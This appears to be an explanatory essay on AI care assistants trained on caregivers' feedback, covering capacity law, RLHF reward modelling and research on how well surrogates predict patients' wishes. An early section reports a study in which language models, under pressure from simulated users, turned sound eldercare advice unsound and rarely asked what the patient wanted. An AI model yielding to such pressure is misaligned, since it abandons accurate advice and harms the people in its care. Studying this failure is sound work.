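# AI systems trained on caregivers' feedback: whose preferences they learn, and how to tell when these are not the person's own

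## Who is served, who answers and how a model learns from the answers

Developers often train AI systems on human feedback. People compare a system's outputs and mark the ones they prefer, and training makes similar outputs more likely. These people are usually paid raters or the system's users. But some systems serve people who cannot give this feedback or are not asked for it, such as adults with dementia, people with profound intellectual disabilities, young children and people who do not speak. A relative or care worker then answers for them, and the system learns from one person how to treat another. Medicine and law have dealt with a similar arrangement for decades, when a family member makes treatment decisions for a patient who cannot make them.

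Ruth, an invented example, is 81 and has moderate dementia. She lives at home with an AI assistant that consists of a voice in the kitchen and a few sensors. It decides when to remind her to drink or lock the door, which afternoon activities to suggest, and how closely to monitor her movements. Every evening, an app shows her daughter Anna pairs of things the assistant did or might have done, and Anna taps the one she prefers. The company that runs the assistant tunes it on Anna's choices. Ruth never sees the app. Real projects come close to this. *Caregiver-in-the-Loop AI* (Lai, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a dementia reminder system whose questions caregivers approve or rewrite. The rewrites guide later questions, though the study tested the system only with simulated caregivers.

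It helps to distinguish four roles. Ruth is the person served, meaning that the system runs for her sake and its behaviour affects her life. Anna is the caregiver, and each of her taps is a caregiver label. The user is whoever is operating the system at a given moment, which is Anna when she opens the app and Ruth when she answers the voice in the kitchen. The developer decides which pairs Anna sees, how the app words its question, and what happens to her taps afterwards.

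Most software serves the person who uses it, and much work on AI alignment assumes this. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when the user and the person served are different people. The study gave language models 112 eldercare cases in two versions, one with the older patient asking for advice and one with the patient's adult child asking, and had the simulated user press for a clinically worse option. Over five turns, this pressure raised the rate at which sound advice turned unsound by 35.4 percentage points when the patient applied it and by 33.4 when the child did, a difference well within the margin of error. Poor care is equally bad whoever requests it, so the similar rates are less telling than how seldom the models asked the adult child what the parent wanted. They raised the matter in 12.6% of the responses where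 the advice first became unsound, and in 17.5% of the final responses where it had stayed sound. The patients were fictional and a language model did the grading, so the exact rates deserve little weight.

### Capacity, and four groups of people served

Capacity is the ability to make a particular decision. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which covers England and Wales, divides it into four parts: understanding the relevant information, retaining it long enough to decide, using or weighing it, and communicating the choice by any means. Someone who cannot do one of these because of an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain lacks capacity for that matter at that time. A diagnosis or old age alone does not establish this. Under the Act's opening principles, everyone is presumed to have capacity, and whoever doubts it must show otherwise. An unwise choice is not enough to show that someone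 lacks capacity, and others must take all practicable steps to help the person decide before treating them as unable to do so. The official *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* mention finding a setting where the person is comfortable, or bringing in an expert to help them express their views.

The same person can have capacity for one decision and lack it for another. *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a public guide from the charity Mind, gives moving into a care home as an example of a complicated decision that someone may be unable to make even if they can still make simpler ones. Ruth can probably choose between a walk and the radio, but it is much less clear whether she can weigh a year of location tracking. She may therefore have capacity to decide about some of the assistant's jobs but not others, and for some of them she could do the rating herself. In *AI-Care* (Yadav, Agarwal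 and colleagues, 2026), four women with mild to moderate dementia, aged 84 on average, tried a voice assistant for reminders and to-do lists and then scored it on five-point scales. Four people are too few to support a general claim, but they are enough to show that a diagnosis like Ruth's is no reason not to ask her for ratings.

The people for whom caregivers answer fall into four groups, and a caregiver label stands for something different in each.

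Adults who have lost capacity, as Ruth has for some decisions, have a history of earlier choices. Anna watched her mother accept and refuse things for decades. If Ruth used to react badly to being told what to do, Anna can take that into account when she rates a reminder, though Ruth's preferences may have changed since then.

Adults who never had capacity for the decisions in question, such as many people with profound intellectual disabilities, left no such record, so there are no past considered choices to reconstruct. The remaining evidence is how the person responds now: what they reach for, push away, laugh at or find distressing. A caregiver who has spent years learning to read those signs may be the best source and also the only one, which makes her interpretations hard to check.

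Most children lack the capacity to make large decisions now but will gain it later. Their parents' authority has a different legal basis, and the powers that the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* gives to people who look after others do not apply to anyone under 16, with a narrow exception. For a machine-learning system, children are distinctive because their preferences are still forming, and a system that chooses a child's stories and games will help shape them. A five-year-old will also be able, by fifteen, to object to what her parents taught the system.

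Some people have capacity but cannot easily communicate. A stroke can leave a person with aphasia, a loss of language, while her judgment stays intact. Some nonspeaking people understand everything said around them, while others also have intellectual disabilities, and an observer cannot tell which from silence alone. Unlike the children and adults without capacity described above, who need somebody else to do part of the deciding, people with capacity can decide for themselves. If a husband labels data for his wife with aphasia and gets her preference wrong, he overrules a decision she has already made.

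The law makes the same distinction. In English law, according to the *Explanatory Notes*, a person with any residual ability to communicate, even by blinking an eye for yes or no, does not count as unable to communicate a decision. Under Utah Code's *Uniform Health Care Decisions Act*, in force since January 2026, a person who needs technological assistance or another person's support to communicate a decision can still have capacity. A developer owes such a person a better way to communicate, with the caregiver as interpreter at most. English law treats someone with complete locked-in syndrome, who cannot move even an eye, as unable to decide, although according to the notes such a person probably still understands and weighs information. A new device that picked up a signal from her would therefore change her legal position even though her mental abilities were the same.

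### Surrogates and advance directives

A surrogate is a person who makes treatment decisions for a patient who lacks the capacity to make them. In Utah, as in most American states, the patient may have appointed an agent beforehand in a power of attorney for health care, or a court may have appointed a guardian. If there is neither, a default surrogate is chosen from a ranked list that starts with anyone the patient has identified for the purpose, then the spouse, then an adult child or parent, and so on down to friends who know the patient's values. If Ruth is a widow who named nobody, her daughter Anna is next in line. Anna would have to follow Ruth's wishes as far as she could discover them, and otherwise act in Ruth's best interest. Medical ethicists have long disputed whether the two standards should be applied in that order.

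An advance directive lets a person, while still able, appoint an agent, give instructions about future care, or do both. Others may still have to guess what the person wants, because, as Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) point out in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, many people never complete a directive and none gives clear instructions for every situation. Ruth's assistant would find even less guidance in one. The optional form in the Utah Code has boxes to mark on life-sustaining treatment, tube feeding and pain relief. It has no box for whether a speaker may tell Ruth to drink water four times in an afternoon, and about the closest of its printed choices is a line for how important being independent is to the signer.

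When Anna installs an app and rates what it does, her role resembles a surrogate's, but none of the legal safeguards on surrogates apply. Before a default surrogate can act in Utah, a court or a qualified clinician, not a family member, must find that the patient lacks capacity. The patient can object to that finding. She can also disqualify a particular relative from deciding for her, even when she no longer has the capacity to write a directive, as long as she makes her wish clear. The surrogate owes her a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act for her and not for oneself. A single reminder arguably doesn't need such safeguards, since the stakes are much lower than in a decision about a ventilator and, as Mind notes, friends and family can assess capacity for straightforward day-to-day actions. That argument is less convincing for a system that uses a few weeks of taps to make years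 of decisions, some of them about surveillance.

### How preference training works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to turn such taps into behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps: start with a language model that can already follow instructions, collect preference data and train a reward model on them, then optimise the language model against the reward model. RLHF is now one of several training stages. Others teach the model the format of a helpful answer, or train it on problems whose solutions a program can check. No program can check whether Ruth wanted a third reminder, so her assistant needs somebody's preferences to learn from.

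The data are mostly pairwise comparisons. Suppose Ruth has drunk nothing since lunch, and Anna is shown two ways the assistant could respond. In behaviour A, it reminds Ruth aloud every fifteen minutes until she drinks. In behaviour B, it reminds her once and then leaves her alone. Anna taps A, and the developer stores the situation, the behaviour she chose and the one she rejected.

The reward model, usually a language model with a small extra layer, takes a situation and a behaviour and returns a single number, r. The Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, links these numbers to the taps:

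P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The left side is the probability that the rater picks A. If both behaviours have the same score, it is one half. If A scores one point higher, it is about 0.73, and with a lead of three points, about 0.95. During training, the computer calculates the probability that the current scores give to Anna's choice in each stored pair, and takes the negative logarithm of that probability as the penalty. With A one point ahead, the penalty is 0.31 if Anna tapped A and 1.31 if she tapped B. The computer then repeatedly adjusts the reward model's parameters to lower the average penalty, until the scores predict Anna's taps about as well as they can. Only differences between scores affect the predictions, so adding ten to every score would leave them unchanged. A high score therefore means only that the rater tends to pick that behaviour over the alternatives,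 not that it is good for Ruth.

Once trained, the reward model takes Anna's place. The assistant generates behaviours, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the assistant's parameters so that high-scoring behaviours become more frequent. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, so that the quantity to maximise is the average of

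r(x) − β log(π(x) / π₀(x))

where π(x) is the probability that the tuned assistant produces behaviour x, π₀(x) is the probability before tuning, and β sets how strongly the penalty pulls. Anna might rate three hundred pairs; the reward model can then score a hundred thousand behaviours she will never look at, including ones in situations she never considered. Lambert calls the reward signal at best a proxy for the real objective and warns of over-optimisation, in which training keeps raising the score after the score has stopped tracking what people want. Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and fit the assistant to the comparisons directly. The best known of them, direct preference optimisation, keeps the same formula.

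That formula uses only two behaviours, two scores and a tap, so it has no term for whose preference the tap expresses. Anna may have tapped A because she thought her mother would choose it, which answers a prediction question ("what would she choose?"). She may have tapped it because she wants it for her mother, which answers a wish question ("what do you want for her?"). Or she may have tapped it because she sleeps better knowing that Ruth has had her water. The stored record is the same in each case, and so is the reward model trained on it.

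In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) assume that a rater has an implicit preference distribution, a weight for every possible output, and picks between two outputs with probability proportional to their weights. They prove that the best-fitting reward model then reproduces those weights, so that exp(r(x)) is proportional to the rater's weight for x. They also simulated a rater whose distribution had two peaks, trained a small network on about 33,000 of its choices, and recovered both peaks. The proof requires raters who choose by this rule and comparisons that cover every possible pair, and Anna's evenings with the app will satisfy neither condition exactly. Still, it shows that as the data improve, training tends towards the preference distribution of the person who taps. More taps from Anna therefore give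 a more accurate picture of Anna's choices, which reflects Ruth's preferences only so far as Anna chooses as Ruth would.

OpenAI's researchers ran into a milder form of this problem early on. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, has a section headed "Who are we aligning to?" The researchers answered that it was about forty contractors, who followed instructions the researchers had written and worked on prompts from OpenAI's customers. They did not claim that any of these people were the right source of preferences. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so readers could at least see that there was no single preference to learn. Ruth's assistant has only one rater, Anna. If Anna is consistent, her data will look clean and the reward model will fit them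 well, even if Ruth would have tapped the opposite way every time.

Two questions follow. Whose preferences should a system like Ruth's assistant aim at? And if it had learned someone else's, how would anyone notice?

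## How accurately relatives predict a patient's choices

While Ruth can still answer for herself, a researcher can measure how well Anna's taps match what Ruth would choose. Clinical researchers have done this for decades with treatment decisions. In the standard design, a patient who still has capacity hears a few hypothetical scenarios and says whether she would want a particular treatment in each. Her surrogate hears the same scenarios separately and predicts her answers. The surrogate's accuracy, also known as agreement, is the share of predictions that match the patient's answers.

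Researchers test surrogates' predictions with invented cases because, once a real patient has lost capacity, nobody can establish which treatment she wants and compare it with her surrogate's decision. Shalowitz and colleagues quote one scenario in which the patient is in a coma after a major stroke and cannot breathe without a machine.

### The 2006 meta-analysis

*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006), a meta-analysis that pooled 16 studies, found that surrogates predicted patients' choices correctly 68% of the time, with a confidence interval from 63% to 72%. Most of this literature starts from that figure. The analysis covered 151 scenarios, 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, and 19,526 paired answers. The confidence interval describes the average, and results for single scenarios vary much more. Surrogates were right 79% of the time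 when the scenario was the patient's current health, but only 58% of the time for dementia and for stroke, two conditions that often make a surrogate necessary.

Surrogates whom the patient had chosen predicted the patient's choices correctly 69% of the time, compared with 68% for surrogates assigned by law. Surrogates who had already discussed the patient's preferences with the patient were no more accurate than the rest.

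More than 90% of the scenarios concerned a treatment needed to save or prolong life, so the average mostly reflects far graver decisions than any that Ruth's assistant makes. The meta-analysis also counted answers of "uncertain" as acceptance of treatment. *Advance Care Planning in Dementia* (Harrison Dening, King and colleagues, 2016) used the same rule because doctors usually treat unless someone refuses. The rule is a fair model of what happens in a hospital, but a rougher measure of what relatives know. A daughter who says she has no idea whether her mother wants resuscitation is counted as correct if her mother does want it.

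Later reviews cover more studies but do not replace the pooled figure. Spalding (2021), in *Accuracy in Surrogate End‐of‐Life Medical Decision‐Making*, examined 25 studies and found that they generally reported poor surrogate accuracy, but that the quality of their methods varied and their results may not generalise.

The effect of discussion is less settled than the 2006 result suggests. Clayton, Supiano and colleagues (2024), in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, reviewed 34 articles and credited discussion or planning with better predictions in five of them. In one of the five, Sulmasy's 1998 study of 300 patient-surrogate pairs, the odds of a correct prediction were 1.89 times as high when the patient had discussed end-of-life care in detail with the surrogate. This is a correlation, and families who talk about dying may already understand one another better.

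Another of the five is a 1997 trial that randomly assigned 60 older women and their proxies either to a discussion of the woman's values, with the proxy listening, or to no discussion. In 27 of 30 situations, the proxies who had listened did not do significantly better than the others, and their percentage of matches was higher in only 11, although Clayton and colleagues list the trial as a success. In Moorman's 2008 survey of 2,750 pairs, which they also tabulate, discussion was associated with fewer "don't know" answers, but no kind of planning was associated with fewer errors.

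The newest trials are somewhat more encouraging. *Effectiveness of Dyadic Advance Care Planning*, by Liu, Ho and colleagues, reviews 14 randomised trials in which patients and caregivers planned together. It concludes that these sessions "may improve" agreement within the pair, but its evidence is firmer for other outcomes, such as whether the patient completed an advance directive. On this evidence, a conversation with Ruth would probably leave Anna with fewer blanks and might correct a few of her mistakes.

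### Studies of dementia

Clayton and colleagues collected accuracy figures from studies that involved dementia or another cognitive impairment. The median is 71%, and half of the figures lie between 64% and 75%. The lowest figure, 33%, and the highest, 100%, both come from a single study of 14 patient-surrogate pairs. All eight surrogates who watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia correctly predicted which of three kinds of care their own patient would want, compared with two of the six who had only heard a description.

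The studies behind the median also differ in other ways. Some interviewed people who had dementia, while others asked people without it to imagine having it. Measured accuracy also depends on how a study counts uncertainty. In Moorman's survey, surrogates made errors in 12% to 22% of cases and were uncertain in another 11% to 16%. Accuracy was therefore 62% to 77% if uncertainty counts as a miss, as it does in the review, and 78% to 88% if only errors count. Dementia was among the hardest conditions to predict for in the 2006 data, but not in Bravo's 2017 study of 235 pairs, where surrogates were right 71% of the time about severe dementia and 36% of the time about stroke.

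Two other results in the review are more relevant to Ruth because she already has dementia. In Chau's 2010 study in Hong Kong, caregivers predicting whether an older person would want to live in residential care were right 79.5% of the time when the person had no cognitive impairment and 62.5% when the person had one. In Reamy's 2013 study of 198 pairs, agreement fell slightly each year as the disease progressed, by 2.76 points on a measure that ran from 50 to 110. Perhaps caregivers gradually lose track of what the person wants, or perhaps people with dementia answer less consistently, but agreement figures alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

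Harrison Dening and colleagues interviewed 60 people in England with early dementia, all of whom had the capacity to take part, and separately interviewed a relative or friend of each. They asked about antibiotics, resuscitation and tube feeding in three situations: the person's present health, a severe stroke with coma, and advanced cancer. In the coma scenario, 47% of the people with dementia wanted antibiotics, 33% wanted resuscitation and 38% wanted tube feeding. The relatives and friends predicted 29%, 17% and 27%, so they expected more refusals than there were. According to the paper's abstract, they erred towards too much treatment, but its tables contradict this.

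In the cancer scenario, 37% of the people with dementia wanted tube feeding, and 37% of the carers predicted that they would. But only 39% of the pairs matched on that question, so most carers were wrong about their own relative. A developer who compared only the group percentages would miss these errors.

Average agreement across all nine questions was also 39%, but this figure is not comparable with the 68%. On antibiotics in present health, 98% of the people with dementia said yes and 95% of the carers predicted yes. Even if every "no" fell in a different pair, at least 93% of the pairs would match on a plain yes or no, but the paper reports 71%. The most likely explanation is that a match required the same point on the five-point answer scale, so "definitely" against "probably" counted as a miss. The study is good evidence that carers' predictions can lean in one direction, but not that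 carers of people with dementia are much less accurate than other surrogates.

### Agreement and kappa

Relatives could reach an accuracy of 68%, which is better than a coin toss, without knowing anything about the individual patient, if enough patients give the same answer. For example, if nearly everyone wants a treatment, a relative who simply says yes will usually be right.

Kappa is a measure of agreement that corrects for this. It compares the observed share of matches with the share one would expect if patients and relatives each said yes as often as they do now, but without any connection between the two answers:

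kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

A study of stroke decisions by Bryant, Skolarus and colleagues (2013) provides an extreme example. It shares its main title, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, with the 2006 meta-analysis. The researchers interviewed 200 patients who had come to an emergency department for something other than a stroke, and the relative or friend who was with each of them. They first asked whether the patient would want tPA, a drug that dissolves clots, or no treatment for a stroke. In 191 pairs both chose tPA, and in one pair both chose no treatment. In four pairs only the patient chose tPA, and in another four only the companion did.

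Observed agreement is therefore 192 out of 200, or 96%. Among both patients and relatives, 195 (97.5%) said yes. By chance, both would say yes in 0.975 × 0.975 = 95.06% of pairs and both would say no in 0.025 × 0.025 = 0.06%, so the expected agreement is 95.1%. Kappa is then (0.960 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951), or about 0.18. It is low because the drug is so popular that chance alone would produce almost all of the 96% agreement.

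The study's counts also allow a simpler comparison between how accurate the relatives were and how accurate they would have been if they had all ignored the patient and given the most common answer among the patients.

| Choice | Pairs that matched | Kappa | Matches if every relative gave the commonest answer | Relatives' mean certainty (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tPA or no treatment | 96% | 0.18 | 97.5% | 8.4 |
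| tPA or a procedure to remove the clot | 87% | 0.07 | 90.5% | 8.0 |
| tPA or an ordinary clinical trial | 74% | 0.11 | 78.5% | 7.8 |
| tPA or a trial that shifts patients towards the better-performing treatment | 49% | −0.02 | 58% | 7.5 |

In all four cases, assuming that every patient would give the most common answer was more accurate than asking the relatives. The comparison is slightly unfair to the relatives, who did not know which answer was most common. They also heard the questions in the same words as the patients did, and only afterwards rated how certain they were that the patient had chosen the same. So some may have given the choice they would make for the patient instead of a prediction. Still, there is no sign here that the relatives knew much about the individual patient.

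Bryant and colleagues regard the low kappas as misleading. When nearly everyone gives the same answer, kappa's estimate of chance agreement is so high that a few mismatches can push kappa close to zero, which statisticians call the kappa paradox. They prefer AC1, which estimates chance agreement on a yes-or-no question as 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of yes answers. With q at 97.5%, that estimate is only 4.9%, and the same 200 pairs that had a kappa of 0.18 have an AC1 of 0.96.

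Which of the two to use depends on what one wants to know. A hospital can use the plain 96% to estimate how often a relative's decision would give the patient the treatment she wanted. For judging whether relatives recognise an unusual patient, the relevant cases are the five patients who would have refused the drug, and relatives identified one of them. In the second scenario, relatives identified two of the 19 patients who wanted the clot removed. A model that serves one person can learn what most people want from other sources, so it is mainly useful for her caregiver to tell it where her wishes are unusual.

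The pooled 68% is not corrected for chance agreement. If 70% of patients refuse a treatment, a surrogate who predicts refusal every time beats that average without knowing anything about any patient. In *Substituted judgment* (1991), a study of resuscitation decisions among chronically ill elderly patients, agreement ranged from 59% to 88%, but kappa never rose above 0.3. Doctors also predicted poorly, so asking them instead of relatives would not have solved the problem.

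### How sure relatives are

In that 1991 study, 87% of patients expected their family to represent their wishes accurately, although only 16% had ever discussed resuscitation with the relative concerned. Relatives are also confident in their own accuracy.

Medical Xpress' *Health surrogates for older adults often don't know their care preferences* (2018) describes a study by the Yale geriatrician Terri Fried and her colleagues. They telephoned 349 patients aged 55 and over and, separately, their surrogates, and asked whether the patient would find each of three outcomes of a serious illness acceptable: being confined to bed, being unable to recognise family members, and having severe daily pain. Three quarters of the surrogates were "extremely confident" that they knew the patient's views, but only 21% were right about all three outcomes.

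That contrast makes the surrogates look less accurate than they were on each question. For each outcome, between 54% and 59% of them were right. Anyone who is right 56% of the time on three unrelated questions gets all three right about 18% of the time, so the 21% is mostly a consequence of asking three questions. It matters more that the extremely confident surrogates were no more accurate than the others.

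*End-of-life decision-making confidence in surrogates of African-American dialysis patients* (2012) covers 58 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates' confidence averaged 3.23 out of 4, but only 34.5% of them matched the patient on the goals of care near the end of life. Confidence correlated weakly (0.31) with agreement about life-sustaining treatment and was not significantly associated with agreement about goals. Some of this mismatch may arise because confidence scales mostly measure things other than knowledge of the patient's preferences. In the five-item scale used in *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*, only one item is about understanding those preferences. The others are about deciding under stress, asking about risks and benefits, handling pressure from other people, and talking to doctors and nurses, all of which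 a surrogate can do well while being wrong about what the patient wants.

The largest recent study, *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025), used survey data on 667 people aged 50 and over in Switzerland whose partners had also taken part. Respondents predicted how important their partner found 11 aspects of the end of life, such as choosing where to die or not dying alone, and their partner's wishes about three medical treatments. Depending on the question, 35% to 81% answered exactly right, while more than 80% believed they knew their partner's wishes "rather" or "very" well.

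People who said they knew their partner's treatment wishes very well scored about half a point higher, out of three, than those who said they knew them badly or not at all. On the 11 broader questions, the difference was 0.66 points. It was no longer statistically significant when a prediction only had to be right about whether something was important or unimportant to the partner.

The questionnaire's design may explain part of the result for treatments. Respondents could tick "I have no idea", which earned no point, and people who say they do not know their partner's wishes presumably tick it more often. The researchers also warn that some couples may have filled in the questionnaire together, which would inflate accuracy. The best score was again on a question where people hardly differ. About 95% of respondents wanted to forgo life-prolonging treatment if they were incapacitated with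 little hope of recovery, and 81% predicted their partner's answer correctly. Predictions were least accurate on choosing where to die, where 42% got even the general direction of their partner's answer wrong.

In the stroke study, relatives' agreement with patients fell from 96% to 49% as the questions got harder, but their certainty fell only from 8.4 to 7.5 on a ten-point scale. They seem to have sensed which questions were harder, but not how much harder. If Anna's app asked her how sure she was of each tap, her answers might help the developer find difficult questions, but they would be a poor way to judge whether Anna predicts Ruth well.

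### The limits of hypothetical scenarios

The scenario method isolates the surrogate's knowledge of the patient's stated preferences and checks it against the patient's own answers, which studies of real decisions cannot do. *When Life Imitates Art* (2014), a chapter on surrogates at the end of life, objects that researchers have become preoccupied with this method. The chapter compares it to the *Newlywed Game*, an American television quiz in which spouses guess each other's answers, and argues that counting correct guesses has drawn attention away from how surrogates actually decide. A real surrogate may consult doctors and siblings over several days and see how the patient responds to treatment, none of which happens in a telephone interview.

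The patients' answers are not fully reliable either. Harrison Dening and colleagues suspect that some of their participants with dementia may have found it too difficult to imagine a coma or advanced cancer, and up to 13% of the participants with dementia answered "unsure" on a given question. Preferences also change. Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025), in *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, reviewed 25 studies and found 10 in which at least half of the patients changed their preferences over time. In *Stability over time in the preferences of older persons for life-sustaining treatment* (2013), by contrast, 86% of 85 older people in Granada gave the same preferences after 18 months. The Spanish participants came from primary care and the others were seriously ill, which may explain much of the difference. If a patient would answer differently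 next month, a surrogate can understand her and still predict today's answer wrongly, and even a perfect account of her values would not predict every answer.

*Family decision making at end of life*, a review of 51 studies, reports that surrogates predicted patients' choices better in more extreme scenarios, when they had to pick an answer, and when researchers explicitly told them to choose as the patient would. Anna's app makes her pick an answer, but its pairs are rarely extreme and it asks only which behaviour she prefers. Her answers may therefore match Ruth's choices less often than the clinical figures suggest. Ruth's case has an advantage over the clinical ones because she can still choose between a walk and the radio, so for many of the assistant's decisions a developer could check Anna's answers against Ruth's real choices.

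## Why caregivers' answers differ from the person's own

A developer could compare Anna's taps with Ruth's choices to see how often they differ, but what to do about it depends on the cause. If Anna doesn't know what her mother likes, someone can tell her, but that won't help if she already knows and still taps for something else. Research on surrogates and carers suggests five reasons for a mismatch. Anna may be answering a different question from the one the developer meant, or assuming that Ruth is like her. She may choose more cautiously for Ruth than Ruth would for herself, or give weight to her own worry and workload. She also cannot see some of what matters to Ruth, such as how Ruth feels.

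### The question the caregiver answers

Researchers who study quality of life often have to ask a relative or care worker, whom they call a proxy, how a patient is doing. In 2005 Pickard and Knight distinguished between a proxy reporting what the patient would say and a proxy giving her own view of the patient. *Informal carers' perception on perspective taking when reporting as proxies* (Dagne, Doherty and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with pain. Researchers can ask a carer how much pain the person would report if they could communicate, or how much pain the carer thinks the person is in.

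The first wording is a prediction question. The second amounts to "how is she feeling?", which carers answer from their own judgement. A third question, the wish question, is "what do you want for her?", and all three can have different answers. On a wet afternoon, Anna might expect her mother to say she is happy indoors, think she seems lonely, and want her to go to a lunch club. The app's question is closest to the wish question.

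How far caregivers' answers differ from the person's own depends partly on whose viewpoint they are asked to take. *Self-reported quality of life in progressive cognitive decline* (Kinchin, 2025) reports a meta-analysis of 96 studies that compared proxies' ratings of quality of life in dementia with people's ratings of their own. The average gap was 0.53 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely the ratings spread) when proxies gave their own view, and 0.25 when they tried to answer as the person would. Agreement about individuals, measured by the intraclass correlation, was about 0.26 for the proxy's own view and 0.36 for the attempted prediction, where 1 means that the two sets of ratings are identical. Asking proxies to predict the person's answer therefore seems to remove about half of the average gap but leave most of the disagreement about particular people. The studies varied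 widely in design, which may explain some of the difference between the two viewpoints.

*Examining interrater agreement between self-report and proxy-report responses*, a study of older people in aged care, also found that family members came closer to the person's own answers when they answered as the person would. Dagne and colleagues describe the wider evidence as mixed, with none on whether proxies keep to the viewpoint they are told to take. *Exploring the views of being a proxy* therefore recommends two sets of answer boxes, one for each viewpoint. When Dagne and colleagues asked 29 carers how best to tell health professionals about the pain of someone with dementia, 11 preferred to answer as the person would, 7 preferred to give their own view and 10 thought either would do.

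Many relatives who make decisions for a patient focus more on the patient's wellbeing than on the patient's preferences. In a 2017 study of hospitalised older adults led by the physician Rohit Devnani, 78% of surrogates did so. To turn their attention back to what the patient would want, Paul Hofmann, a healthcare ethics consultant quoted in Relias Media's *Study*, suggests asking them what the patient would say if able to wake up and state a preference.

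That helps only if the relative thinks the stated preference should settle the matter. Mortensen, Nåden and colleagues (2024), in *A qualitative study of family members' perspectives regarding decision-making*, interviewed 13 relatives of residents in three Norwegian nursing homes. One daughter was troubled that staff let her mother decline food in the evening, because her mother's blood sugar was then very low in the morning. A son said that if his father refused care, something must be wrong, and staff should try to persuade him. These relatives knew what the resident had said, but they thought refusals often failed to express the resident's real values. In some cases they may have been right. If Anna reasons this way, her taps will differ from Ruth's answers even if she knows those answers well.

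### Projection

According to Relias Media, Hofmann thinks surrogates impose their own preferences mainly because they assume the patient shares them. Using one's own preferences to guess someone else's is called projection. The study *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* measured it in 90 pairs of relatives: 30 married couples, 30 parent-child pairs, and 30 sibling pairs. Each person ranked 47 statements about the end of life, such as not wanting to die alone, by sorting them into nine columns from lowest to highest priority. Later in the same session, they ranked the statements again as they thought their relative would.

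The predictions had an average correlation of 0.68 with the predictor's own ranking and only 0.42 with the relative's real one. (A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match, and 0 no relationship.) Some of that 0.42 reflects shared background, since a daughter who ranks family closeness highly may have a mother who does too. The researchers removed this part with a partial correlation, which measures how far the predictions track the relative's ranking once the predictor's own ranking is taken into account:

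partial = (r(P,R) − r(P,O) × r(O,R)) / √((1 − r(P,O)²) × (1 − r(O,R)²))

P is the prediction, O is the predictor's own ranking, R is the relative's ranking, and r is the correlation between two of them. The result was 0.26, so people knew something about their relatives beyond what they had in common.

The formula also gives an estimate of how well people would have done by pure projection, giving their own ranking as their prediction. If r(P,R) is 0.42, r(P,O) is 0.68 and the partial correlation is 0.26, then r(O,R), the correlation between the two relatives' own rankings, must be about 0.36. This is approximate, because it treats averages over 180 people as if they came from one pair. But it suggests that pure projection would have scored about 0.36, not far below the 0.42 that people reached by trying to predict.

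Projection is reasonable when two people are alike, and one of the studies in the 2006 meta-analysis found that it may help surrogates. The ranking study also sorted people into groups with similar outlooks. In 32% of cases, the prediction fell into the same group as both people's own rankings, so projecting did no harm. In 24% it matched only the predictor's group, and in 9% only the relative's. Projection cannot explain the remaining third, which matched neither.

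Projection seems to work less well across generations. Predictions fell into the relative's own group 55% of the time among siblings, 38% among spouses and 32% among parents and children. In a 2011 study of 202 pairs that Clayton and colleagues tabulate, the average difference between the surrogate's prediction and the patient's answer was 0.10 points for spouses and 0.56 for adult children. Anna is a daughter, so she belongs to the less accurate group in both studies.

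The ranking study probably gives a high estimate of projection. Its participants had just ranked the statements for themselves, which would have made their own order easy to repeat. They were also 35 years old on average and mostly in good health, so probably few had much reason to discuss these matters with their relatives.

### Caution on someone else's behalf

People may also make a different choice for a partner than the one they predict the partner would make. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, asked 153 people in relationships to imagine an illness that would be fatal without a burdensome treatment. Successful treatment would restore the patient's present health, while failed treatment would leave the patient bedbound in one scenario and unaware in another. The chance of success fell in steps from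 90% to 10%, and the researchers recorded when each participant switched from accepting the treatment to refusing it. In random order, participants chose for themselves, chose on behalf of their partner, and predicted what their partner would choose.

On average, participants predicted that their partner would switch from accepting treatment to refusing it at about the same chance of success as they would themselves. But when they decided for the partner, they kept accepting treatment until the chance of success was 4.8 percentage points below the predicted switching point. For example, a woman who predicted that her husband would refuse treatment below a 40% chance of success would still accept it for him at about 35%.

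This gap is small, and participants' decisions were still more closely related to their predictions than to their own preferences. A ten-point change in the prediction went with a seven-point change in the decision when the participant's own preference was held constant. The same change in the participant's own preference, with the prediction held constant, went with a change of about three points. Batteux and colleagues did not measure whether the predictions were right, so the study shows only that people depart from what they believe their partner wants. Couples who had discussed the end of life were no more likely to follow their predictions, which may help explain why discussion improves accuracy so little in other studies.

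People may not notice they are doing this. For *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* (2020), the same researchers gave a similar task to 12 older couples and then interviewed them. Excluding one couple with unusual wishes, participants accepted treatment for their partner at a chance of success 8.9 points lower than for themselves. In the interviews, they overwhelmingly said they had meant to decide as their partner would want, although nobody had told them to. When they were unsure what their partner would want, they considered other things, such as giving the partner a better chance of living.

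In Harrison Dening's study of early dementia, by contrast, relatives and friends expected more refusals than there were. That study asked people for predictions, while Batteux and colleagues also asked for decisions, and the extra caution appeared in the decisions. Anna's app asks her to choose, so she may tap the safer option even when she would not predict it. It is uncertain how far this carries over from life-saving treatment to household matters, partly because the cautious option is often less obvious there. For example, a walk carries a risk of falling, but sitting by the radio every day causes weakness, which also makes falls more likely.

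### The caregiver's own stake

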